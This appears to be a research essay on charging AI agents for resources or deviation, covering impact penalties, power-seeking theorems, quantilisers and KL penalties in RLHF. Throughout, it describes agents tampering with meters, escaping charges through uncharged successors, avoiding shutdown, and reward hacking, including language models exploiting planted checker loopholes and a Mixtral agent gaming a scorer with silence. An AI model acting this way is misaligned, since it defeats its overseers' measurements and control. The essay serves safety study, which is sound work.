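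A charge for resources doesn't have to depend on control, so in one respect it is easier to get right than an impact penalty. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, another 2020 post, Armstrong traces the inconsistency to penalties that depend on the best the agent *could* do in future. Such a penalty rewards the agent for limiting its own abilities. For example, the robot on the grid could disable its ability to turn while walking and then go straight down the short corridor itself. This trick mostly stops working if the penalty depends only on what has happened. Electricity that a machine has already used still counts whatever the machine could do next, so the designers only have to decide whether to attribute that use to the agent.

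Deciding which resource use is the agent's own may not be simple. A reader of the grid-world post asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl walks around and breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age and much else, and the reader expected a robust measure to need a lot of such detail about the world. Another reader replied that responsibility was a distraction, and that simple impact measures had already worked in complex environments. That reply may be right about impact, since a measure can penalise a broken vase without identifying who broke it, but charging the agent for its own use requires working out who used the resources.

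### Fooling the meter

The agent can also change the meter's reading without moving the work elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that their theorem doesn't rule this out. The theorem shows that the chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but the agent could still rewrite the chess program to report a win.

Suppose a job is worth 1 and takes 50 kilowatt-hours at a price of 0.01 each. An agent that does the job honestly scores 0.5. It could first tamper with the electricity meter, at a cost of 0.05, so that the meter shows only 5 kilowatt-hours. If C is the number on the meter, the agent now scores 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9. If C is the electricity the agent believes it has used, it scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and does better to leave the meter alone.

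Designers would want an agent that cares about how much electricity it uses, rather than about the meter reading. But they have only readings to work with, and an agent that cares about the reading behaves just like one that cares about electricity until it finds a way to make the reading differ from its actual use.

Calculating the charge outside the agent may help. A reader of Armstrong's 2020 post on time-inconsistency thought that an agent that computed its own penalty could probably find ways to hack it. But if the outside calculation relies on information from the agent, the agent can still influence the result. The reader imagined an agent that promises never to do anything with more than the minimum penalty. If the calculation assumes the agent will keep this promise, it leaves out the actions with higher penalties.

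### Can mildness protect itself?

Kinniment accepts that any charge for thinking will probably have loopholes, but argues that even a poor one may help, because an agent charged for thinking is less likely to search long enough to find them. For the same reason, the charge gives some protection against loopholes in the rest of the goal.

The house-selling model gives rough numbers for this. Suppose one plan in a thousand is an escape, such as building a successor that isn't charged, and is worth 1. The rest are worth anything from 0 to 1, as before. An agent charged 0.02 per plan accepts about one plan in five, with only about a 0.5% chance that the accepted plan is an escape. At a charge of 0.0002, the agent is much choosier and the chance is about 5%. If searching is free, the agent keeps searching until it finds an escape.

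This protection depends on escapes being rare, or at least on the agent not thinking of them first. Kinniment says that there must be enough satisfactory plans that don't involve delegating. Armstrong suspects such plans are scarce, since he thinks creating subagents with the same motivation is almost always a good idea, whatever an AI wants. In systems like *AOrchestra*, delegating is one of the few kinds of action the main agent has. An agent that considers delegating first and finds it satisfactory would stop searching and delegate, even though it is satisficing as intended.

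Kinniment also points out that if the chance of escape is the same at every step, the total chance approaches certainty over time. A 1% chance at each step becomes a 63% chance over 100 steps, and keeping that total below 1% would require a chance of about one in 10,000 at each step. An agent that escapes the charge also loses the mildness the charge produced. It goes back to searching as hard as it can for ways to achieve its goal, including whatever flaws remain in that goal.

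The change could be sudden. In the example, if the agent finds a partial loophole that cuts the charge for examining a plan from 0.02 to 0.0002, the chance that it chooses an escape next rises from 0.5% to 5%. Each partial escape makes a further one more likely. Kinniment warns that this cycle could cause sharp and unexpected changes in behaviour when designers adjust the charge, or when the agent changes its mind about how rewarding various actions are.

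Settling for good enough can also be risky when the options include changes to the agent itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that initially make choices within a small amount ε of the best, measured by total future utility. The agents discount the future, so that utility one step later counts for only γ times as much. An agent may therefore accept a change to its code that does terrible damage much later, because the damage looks small from where it stands. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ today, so the loss can be as large as

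ε/γ^(t−1)

until there is nothing left to lose. Take an agent that can earn at most 1 per step, with γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01. Its whole future is worth at most 10. The possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and by step 67 it has reached the full 10.

Tětek and colleagues find no such growth in agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong goal or slightly wrong beliefs. This is a problem for the self-protection argument, because an agent that optimises U − λC exactly will keep that goal but will also exploit any loophole in C that is worth the trouble. If it optimises loosely, it may overlook the loophole, but it might also accept a change that ruins its goal.

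The result describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do this badly. Their agents can rewrite themselves in any way at every step, and no one corrects them. A machine that could change its code only occasionally, with people checking each change, would have far fewer chances to drift.

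## Does a cost term remove the incentive to seek power?

Even if the charge covers everything an agent and its successors use, and the agent can't escape it, the agent may still find power worth the charge. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that survival and resources help with almost any goal, an idea now called *instrumental convergence*, and other researchers have since proved versions of it. None of their theorems includes a charge for resources, but they help in working out how large a charge would have to be to remove the incentive to seek power.

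### Taking what costs nothing

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine a universe divided into separate regions. An agent's actions in a region can use up or produce resources, and it can spend resources from one region in another. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally. Some people hope that an AI with no interest in humans would not disturb the region where humans live.

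The answer depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions that returns all the resources it needs and produces some extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later generate more than that. If the agent can get a cheap lunch in a region using only resources that its best plan leaves unused, some equally good plan includes the lunch. If the extra resources also let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.

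An agent that cares a little about the region may still extract resources from it. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 12 with them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that it will extract resources if the region's best and worst states differ in value to the agent by less than 2.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proofs depend on the fact that taking resources doesn't by itself lower the agent's utility. Under U − λC it does, so an agent that is indifferent to the region leaves it alone if the charge for taking its resources exceeds the 2 it would gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who expects an AI to ignore humans must argue that the resources aren't worth the cost of getting them. They find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day (about three kilowatt-hours) and holds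 about ten times that much energy in plants and other living matter. A designer who charges the AI for resources is trying to raise the cost enough that they aren't worth taking.

### Counting goals

Those theorems start from a particular goal. Another approach is to ask how many goals would make power worth seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

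POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, and V* is the most reward the agent could collect under R, starting from s. As before, γ discounts later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

If each state's reward is a random number from 0 to 1, a state in which the agent has shut down for good has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

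Turner and colleagues then take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the other choice's options, with different states in the same roles. Under suitable conditions, at least as many rearrangements favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Shutting down usually leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

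These results cover agents that behave optimally in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This is possible because power is an average across goals, so large gains for a few goals can raise it even when there is no gain for most.

Their main result about shutdown concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent would ignore any one-time charge. If taking over a factory costs 1,000, the cost averages 0.001 per step over the first million steps and keeps shrinking after that. To deter this agent, the designers would have to keep charging it for as long as it held the factory.

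### The ghost, the cherry and the apple

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends these results to agents that don't behave optimally. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent in some order, and compare a maximiser with a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

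| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives | 100% |

The maximiser survives in four of the six cases. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive, and its average chance of surviving is also two-thirds. The same average holds for an agent that seeks the *lowest* utility, and for one that usually but not always prefers better outcomes. Two of the three outcomes involve survival, so an agent that distinguishes between them only by their utilities will survive two-thirds of the time on average.

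Turner and Tadepalli call the general property *retargetability*. A way of making decisions is retargetable from A to B if, whenever its settings lead to A, some rearrangement of those settings leads to B. In the example, the settings are the three utilities. If every choice of settings that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two such choices share any of these rearrangements, then at least n times as many choices lead to B as to A. In the example, n is 2.

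An agent that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem may not apply to an incompetent agent either. The learning program DQN never got out of the first room of the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever rewards it received for collecting items, so it couldn't be retargeted to other rooms by changing those rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will produce more retargetable agents, because people want AI that they can direct to many different tasks.

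This counts against the hope that satisficers will have no interest in power. Lowering the threshold doesn't help. With a threshold of 0, all three outcomes are acceptable, and the satisficer has a two-thirds chance of surviving in every row. But the result depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable outcomes. Suppose surviving takes some effort, and the satisficer picks the acceptable outcome that requires the least effort. With its original threshold of 3, it accepts the ghost in the first four rows and survives only in the last two, however small the effort. A charge for surviving changes the maximiser's choices in the same way only if it is more than 5, and any smaller charge leaves all six choices unchanged.

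### How large must the cost be?

With only three possible utilities, a charge has no effect until it reaches 5. In the following illustration, which doesn't come from any of these papers, each outcome's utility is instead an independent random number from 0 to 1. One path leads to a single outcome. The other lets the agent choose among N outcomes, but its charge is higher by κ, which is λ times the extra resources the agent uses.

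If the best of the N outcomes is worth m, the agent takes the larger side when the single outcome is worth less than m − κ. The chance of this is m − κ, or zero if m is less than κ. Averaging over all possible values of m gives the share of goals that favour the larger side:

N/(N + 1) − κ + κ^(N+1)/(N + 1)

| Extra cost κ | 2 outcomes | 9 outcomes | 99 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 90% | 99% |
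| 0.1 | 57% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 40% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 3% | 9% |

A majority of goals no longer favours the larger side once the cost reaches about 0.17 with two outcomes, 0.40 with nine and 0.49 with 99. A cost of 0.5 is enough for any number of outcomes. But that is half the difference between the worst and the best outcomes the agent could imagine, and nearly half of all goals may still favour power at that cost. With a very large number of outcomes, reducing that share to 1% requires a cost of 0.99. An agent facing that cost would also refuse any useful job that needed the same resources.

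A cost of 0.5 is enough only because no outcome is worth more than 1. Suppose power gives the agent a choice among a great many outcomes worth anything up to 10, while the single outcome available without power is still worth at most 1. The best outcome available with power is then worth nearly 10, so the cost must be about 9.5 before turning power down is better for half of all goals. The cost therefore has to grow with the value of what the agent can gain from power. Charging per unit of resources doesn't ensure this, because C measures what the agent uses, not what it gains. An agent that guesses the password to a company's computers uses almost no resources and may gain a great deal.

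An incomplete charge can make the cost of power negative, as with the self-reproducing machine. When N is 2 and power saves the agent 0.1 overall, the share of goals that favour the larger side rises from 67% to 76%.

The calculation also assumes that the charge stays attached to the larger side whatever the agent's goal is. In Turner and colleagues' theorems, the rearrangements move penalties along with rewards, so a reward function that penalises power is one arrangement among many, most of which penalise something else. The theorems still hold for U − λC, but they describe a whole family of objectives, most of which no designer would choose. Turner and Tadepalli count only rearrangements that are among the permitted settings, so their theorem may not apply if designers always put the charge on power.

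### Do the theorems apply to agents that people build?

Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to write good reward functions, which makes some arrangements much more likely than others. In a note added later to *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner calls it a misconception that reward functions specify an AI's goals. Rewards change a network during training, but the trained network need not have more reward as its goal. If so, counting reward functions doesn't show how many trained AIs would have goals that favour power.

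In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue other ends, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Gallow argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who replies that gaining wealth or technology would cost a superintelligence very little is assuming something about what the superintelligence wants. A designer who adds λC to the objective is trying to decide what the agent will count as a cost.

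Gallow then considers an agent with randomly chosen desires, which may include desires about how it gets something as well as what it gets. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. In a series of choices, it tends to favour those that allow more choices later. For example, suppose someone offers the agent ten different prizes, one a day, and each day it can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If it values the prizes independently, there is a 90% chance it will wait on the first day, because nine of the ten prizes come later. This is the case of nine outcomes with no cost.

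But keeping options open isn't always the same as staying alive or gaining power. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stop and be safe or play a round of Russian roulette, and that faces the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires will probably play, because stopping ends the game and playing can lead to more choices. So a bias towards more choices doesn't always make an agent dangerous to people, and charging it for the option that leads to more choices might sometimes discourage something harmless.

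Gallow also finds that such agents tend to preserve their own desires, which would help a cost-sensitive maximiser keep its charge for resources. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. If they are right, designers have less reason to expect the agent to leave λ unchanged.

David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that fears of catastrophe depend on a much stronger claim than the theorems establish. Money is useful to nearly everyone, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An AI could likewise find power useful without wanting it enough to disempower humanity. In Thorstad's view, Turner and colleagues show at most that agents tend to keep their options open and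 avoid shutdown, and they offer little argument that these tendencies would lead agents to take over.

Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most goals favour entering it, which would easily solve the problem of agents that resist shutdown. One could object that a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same. Thorstad finds this objection plausible but points out that it undermines counting states in the first place.

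The cost calculation has the same weakness, because it assumes the agent values the nine outcomes independently. If the agent values all nine equally, they count as one, and the share of goals that favour the larger side is (1 − κ)²/2, which is half at zero cost and less than half at any higher cost. Designers who don't know which differences the agent cares about can't tell whether the majority disappears at a cost of 0.40 or near zero.

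Thorstad's last objection is that the rearranged goals aren't equally likely. A person who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her doesn't have those preferences merely by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Training likewise makes some goals much more likely than others, which is a good reason not to read the percentages in the table as the chance that a trained AI will seek power. They are more useful for estimating how high a price it would take to restrain an agent whose goal the designers don't know.

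Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes). If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it, but not certain to. If the position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, any expected-utility maximiser that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and will accept some cost or risk to get there.

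Suppose an agent values its present position at 0.5, a more powerful one at 0.9, and a failed attempt to reach it at 0. Without a charge, the agent will try if the risk of failure is below 44%. A charge of 0.2 for trying lowers that threshold to 22%. A charge of 0.4 or more removes this agent's incentive to try, while a smaller one only makes it more cautious.

Tarsney also finds a limit to what instrumental convergence can predict. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The charge also has to be highest for these agents, because an agent that could bring about almost anything is choosing among a vast number of outcomes.

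Some writers think that a hard enough task makes an AI dangerous regardless of its goals. Rob Bensinger has argued that most plans for something as difficult as a fast simulation of a human brain would kill everyone if carried out. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner replies that whether an agent gives up some success to be safe depends on how it makes decisions, although the world determines how much it would have to give up.

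One reader answered with an example of two containers of gas joined by an open door. Someone who closes the door will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. The best simple explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven, although a clever enough device could produce one by opening and closing the door at the right moments. The reader thought the scarcity of safe plans might explain a disaster in the same way. Turner maintained that the danger also depends on how an AI generates its plans.

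Like the device at the door, a cost term changes which plans the agent selects but not which plans exist. It helps only if dangerous plans use more of whatever C measures than safe plans that achieve the same thing. The widget example fails this condition if C measures time, because the ransom took less time than an ordinary order.

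## Does a cost term stop an agent exploiting flaws in its goal?

The same condition applies to plans that exploit a flaw in the goal, and many of these plans use very little of the resources the agent is charged for.

Suppose the designers check the colour of the car with a camera. The agent can paint the car, which takes 10 units of resources. It can tape pink film over the lens, which takes one unit, but the film sometimes slips. Or it can take over the computer that keeps the score, which takes 100 units and lets it enter a slightly higher score than a painted car would earn.

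| Price of a unit | Paint the car | Tape film over the lens | Take over the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.949 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

With no charge, the agent takes over the computer. At a price of 0.001 it paints the car, as the designers hoped. At 0.01 it covers the lens with film. The charge works only at prices between about 0.0006 and 0.0056, and designers who hadn't thought of the film would have no reason to keep the price in that range. If the film never slipped, using it would score higher than painting the car at every price above zero.

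Some evidence suggests that exploits often take little effort. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths and programming problems with planted loopholes. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. They then cut the models' written reasoning short at various points and made them answer at once. Models that had learned to use a loophole could earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while models that solved the problems properly needed nearly all of it. One small model, whose checker passed any program containing the word "else", stopped writing out its reasoning. A penalty for each word of reasoning would have encouraged this. But Wang and colleagues chose loopholes that were easy to use, and their method can only detect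 exploits that take less effort than the task, so the experiment doesn't show how many exploits take a lot of effort.

Designers could penalise cheating itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a flat penalty for each time the training process detects a model cheating. In one model, raising the penalty cut the rate of cheating from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another, and the model kept getting better at the real task. This only works if someone can recognise cheating during training, and with a more capable agent, people worry most about exploits they haven't thought of.

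### Choosing at random from the top

Exploits often use few resources, but they are also often unusual. For example, people who paint cars don't normally tape film over cameras. Designers could therefore limit how far an agent departs from a *base distribution*, a trusted spread of actions such as those a person might take in the agent's place, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it.

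The AI-safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in 2015. A *quantiliser* ranks the actions in the base distribution by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability. If q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1%. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

Its advantage over a charge for resources is that the designers don't have to know what to measure. Let c be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm an action does that the goal leaves out. Write p₀(a) for the base probability of an action and p(a) for the probability that the agent takes it. Then for a quantiliser

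Σ p(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p₀(a)·c(a)

The expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent imitated the base distribution. Taylor proved that no other agent with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

A quantiliser discards all but a fraction q of the base distribution and scales up the rest, so it never gives an action a probability above p₀(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and summing over actions gives the guarantee that its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. Conversely, if an agent gives some action a probability above p₀(a)/q, and that action is the only harmful one, the agent breaks the guarantee. The guarantee therefore holds for every possible cost exactly when no action's probability exceeds p₀(a)/q. A quantiliser gets the most utility under this limit because it gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next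 best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

*New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, presents quantilisation as a formal version of satisficing. Quantilisation is even more closely related to charging for search. The agent charged 0.02 for each plan it examines ends up with a random plan from the top fifth of those it might think of, so it is a quantiliser with q = 0.2. Taylor's guarantee therefore covers it, which is probably the best argument for charging an agent for its thinking. But the guarantee requires plans to be drawn at random from a distribution that people trust, and a clever agent directs its search towards whatever scores highest.

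The ceiling also holds however the agent ranks its plans. A quantiliser could rank them by U − λC, and subtracting λC might move the pink film into the top fifth. But the agent's probability of using the film would still be at most five times the film's probability under the base distribution.

Designers still have to choose q. Suppose the values of plans lie evenly between 0 and 1, and imitating the base distribution does hidden harm of k on average. The quantiliser's plan is worth 1 − q/2 on average, and its hidden harm is at most k/q, so it can count on

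1 − q/2 − k/q

The guarantee is highest when q = √(2k), which is the house-selling rule with hidden harm in place of the cost of a draw. If k is 0.0002, the best q is 0.02 and the guarantee is 0.98. Nobody knows k exactly, because it measures what the designers left out.

A quantiliser may also be less likely than Sally the Satisficer to turn itself into a maximiser. MIRI points out that it will rarely do so if the base distribution gives that action a very low probability.

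### Where quantilisers fail

A quantiliser's safety depends on its base distribution. If people in the agent's position would cause a disaster one time in a hundred, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could cause one every time without breaking its guarantee.

Ordinary behaviour might also be less harmless than it looks. Suppose half of all everyday actions eventually prevent some distant harm and the other half eventually cause one. People do no damage on average, because the effects cancel out. If the actions in the top 1% all happened to be harmful, a quantiliser would do the harm without the good that normally balances it. MIRI lists this among the limits Taylor found, along with poor behaviour when the agent chooses repeatedly.

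Repetition is a problem because the factors multiply. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, scores their sum, and has a base distribution that treats all numbers alike. With q at one eighth, it could choose each number separately from the top eighth, making both greater than 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair only one time in 64, so any harm from such pairs becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent instead quantilises the pair as a whole, it picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the same harm becomes only eight times as likely.

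The gap grows quickly with more choices. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. No trade is more than twice as likely as it would be under the coin toss, yet the AI could write the code of a dangerous AI, one trade at a time. It couldn't do this with any reliability if it quantilised the million trades together, but judging whole courses of action in advance is much harder than judging one trade.

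According to a later criticism, a quantiliser is not very different from an optimiser. Suppose the base distribution covers everything a person could write down, including computer programs, and gives each a probability that halves with every extra bit of length. A strategy that takes n bits to describe has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ, so a quantiliser with q around 1/2ⁿ should do about as well as the best strategy of that length. Conversely, an optimiser can describe one of the quantiliser's strategies in about n bits by giving its position in a fixed random list. A quantiliser therefore performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that may output only n bits. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and mostly found it unsatisfactory.

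The criticism is strongest when q is tiny. At one in a million, the quantiliser matches an optimiser with about 20 bits, but at 0.01 it has fewer than seven, which leaves little room to specify an elaborate plot. The comparison also depends on the base distribution favouring short programs. A distribution based on what people do may give even a short destructive program little probability. But when q is large, the agent can't do much better than the people it samples from.

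### A charge for departing from the ordinary

Developers usually restrain language models with a charge instead of a ceiling. They charge for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the agent's behaviour and the base distribution:

KL = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/p₀(a))

This is zero if the agent behaves exactly like the base distribution, and it grows as the agent favours actions that the base distribution makes unlikely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The agent maximises

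E[U] − τ·KL

which is U − λC with the divergence as C and τ (tau) as the price. To find the best probabilities, consider moving a little probability from one action to another. At the optimum this can't help, so U(a) − τ·log(p(a)/p₀(a)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) · e^(U(a)/τ)

where the sign ∝ means "in proportion to". A high price leaves the agent close to its base distribution, and a price near zero makes it a maximiser.

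Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret the charge as the cost of processing information. They start with a single molecule in a box, where pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the space takes work proportional to −log p. They argue that any agent that changes from its initial behaviour to a more selective one incurs the same kind of cost. They also derive the logarithm from three assumptions: the cost of a change depends only on its probability, costs add up over successive changes, and less likely changes cost more. The formula then describes an agent that trades expected utility against this cost.

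Ortega and Braun connect this with Simon's satisficing through an agent that draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far, much like the agent that loses utility for each plan it examines. They prove that 1/τ plays much the same role as the number of draws. They avoid the regress by having the agent search without reasoning about its own limits, so only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off.

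*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the same formula for another purpose. Developers start with a language model trained to predict text, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people will rate highly. They then train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for KL divergence from its original behaviour. The reward model is a proxy for human ratings, and the penalty is meant to keep the language model close to answers that the proxy scores accurately.

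### One strange action

Suppose one action exploits a flaw in the proxy. The base distribution gives it a probability of one in a million, and no ordinary action is worth more than 1. The table shows how likely the agent is to take the exploit if every ordinary action is worth exactly 1, which is the case where the exploit is least likely.

| Proxy value of the exploit | KL charge, τ = 1 | KL charge, τ = 2 | Quantiliser, q = 0.01 |
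|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.0007% | At most 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.009% | At most 0.01% |
| 15 | 55% | 0.1% | At most 0.01% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 1.3% | At most 0.01% |

If the exploit is worth 20, its weight is its base probability of one in a million times e^20 (about 485 million), which is 485. All the ordinary actions together weigh at most e, or 2.7. Making the exploit nearly certain adds a KL penalty of about 14 nats but gains the agent 19. The quantiliser caps the exploit's probability at one in ten thousand, however valuable the exploit looks. For a mild exploit worth 5, the KL penalty is stricter than the quantiliser.

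Doubling τ, the weight on the cost term, helps a good deal, but it also makes the agent less useful. Suppose there is no exploit and the ordinary values lie evenly between 0 and 1. The agent then achieves 0.58 on average at τ = 1 and 0.54 at τ = 2, hardly better than the 0.5 it would get by imitation. The quantiliser achieves 0.995. To match it, the designers would have to lower τ to about 0.005, and the agent would then choose an exploit worth just 1.05 about 80% of the time.

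The charge does limit how much more likely any action can become if the proxy U is bounded. If U always lies between 0 and 1, no action can become more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as under the base distribution. That limit is about 2.7 times at τ = 1 and about 22,000 times at τ = 0.1.

Without such limits, the results can be worse than the table suggests. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as the true value plus an error. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if extreme ones become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, the chance of an error above t might be 1/t³, so an error above 1,000 has a base probability of one in a billion. An agent that arranges to make such an error 1% of the time raises its average proxy score by about 10 or more, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead makes an error above a million once in 100,000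 times, it gains about as much with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By choosing rarer and larger errors, it can push the average proxy score as high as it likes while the charge shrinks towards zero. The true value hardly changes, because the agent behaves as it did before nearly all the time.

Kwa and colleagues find the opposite when errors are *light-tailed* (extreme ones are rare enough) and independent of the true value. If the true value also has no upper limit, lowering the weight on the cost term makes it rise without limit.

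They also consider an agent that takes a random action from those above a threshold. They suggest this as a model of a satisficer, but it also models a quantiliser, with a higher threshold corresponding to a smaller q. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold far enough returns the true value to its starting level, because almost every action that clears a very high threshold does so through a huge error. This doesn't contradict Taylor's theorem, which limits the damage but doesn't promise any benefit.

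To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of the models would greatly overrate. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 and added 13 nats of divergence. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and in real reward models the errors probably do depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL charge can't fully explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Limiting the reward would prevent the failure they describe, but it can introduce other mistakes. For example, a share-trading AI with a limited reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

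### When the trusted behaviour is itself a guess

The base distribution in RLHF is only a model's prediction of what people would write. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent that stays close to such a prediction may still behave very differently from people. The argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could have produced the behaviour it has seen, and gives shorter programs more weight.

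One of those programs behaves just like a person until something happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Until then it predicts human behaviour as well as the honest program does, so past evidence can't rule it out. It is also not much longer, since it needs only some extra code to describe the goal, the triggering event and a search for high-scoring actions. The imitator must therefore give it some weight, and an agent penalised for diverging from the imitator can switch to this program's behaviour for a fixed total penalty, however long it continues.

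If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, the switch uses at most about 693 nats. Even an allowance of 0.01 nats per action adds up to that over about 70,000 actions. More training data barely helps, because there will always be events that have not happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

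A quantiliser is less vulnerable to this if it chooses only once. With q at 0.01, its divergence from the imitator is at most 4.6 nats, so if it picks one plan for its whole life, the switch remains very unlikely. If it quantilises each step separately, each choice can add 4.6 nats, and the total can reach 693 after about 150 choices.

Cohen and colleagues ran a practical test with the language model Mixtral. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher, Mixtral itself played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the program that scored the replies counted each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the silence, and continuing it used almost none.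 The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation.

With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. Even so, 10 nats is enough to make certain something that the base model would do one time in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave like this. Another language model that compared transcripts rated the base model better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent more often, although its divergence per word was lower.

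Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment confirms only part of the theory. The agent found a simple pattern that the base model couldn't rule out, but it didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and the pattern was simple for reasons other than earning the most reward. The ideal imitator is also far beyond anything people can build.

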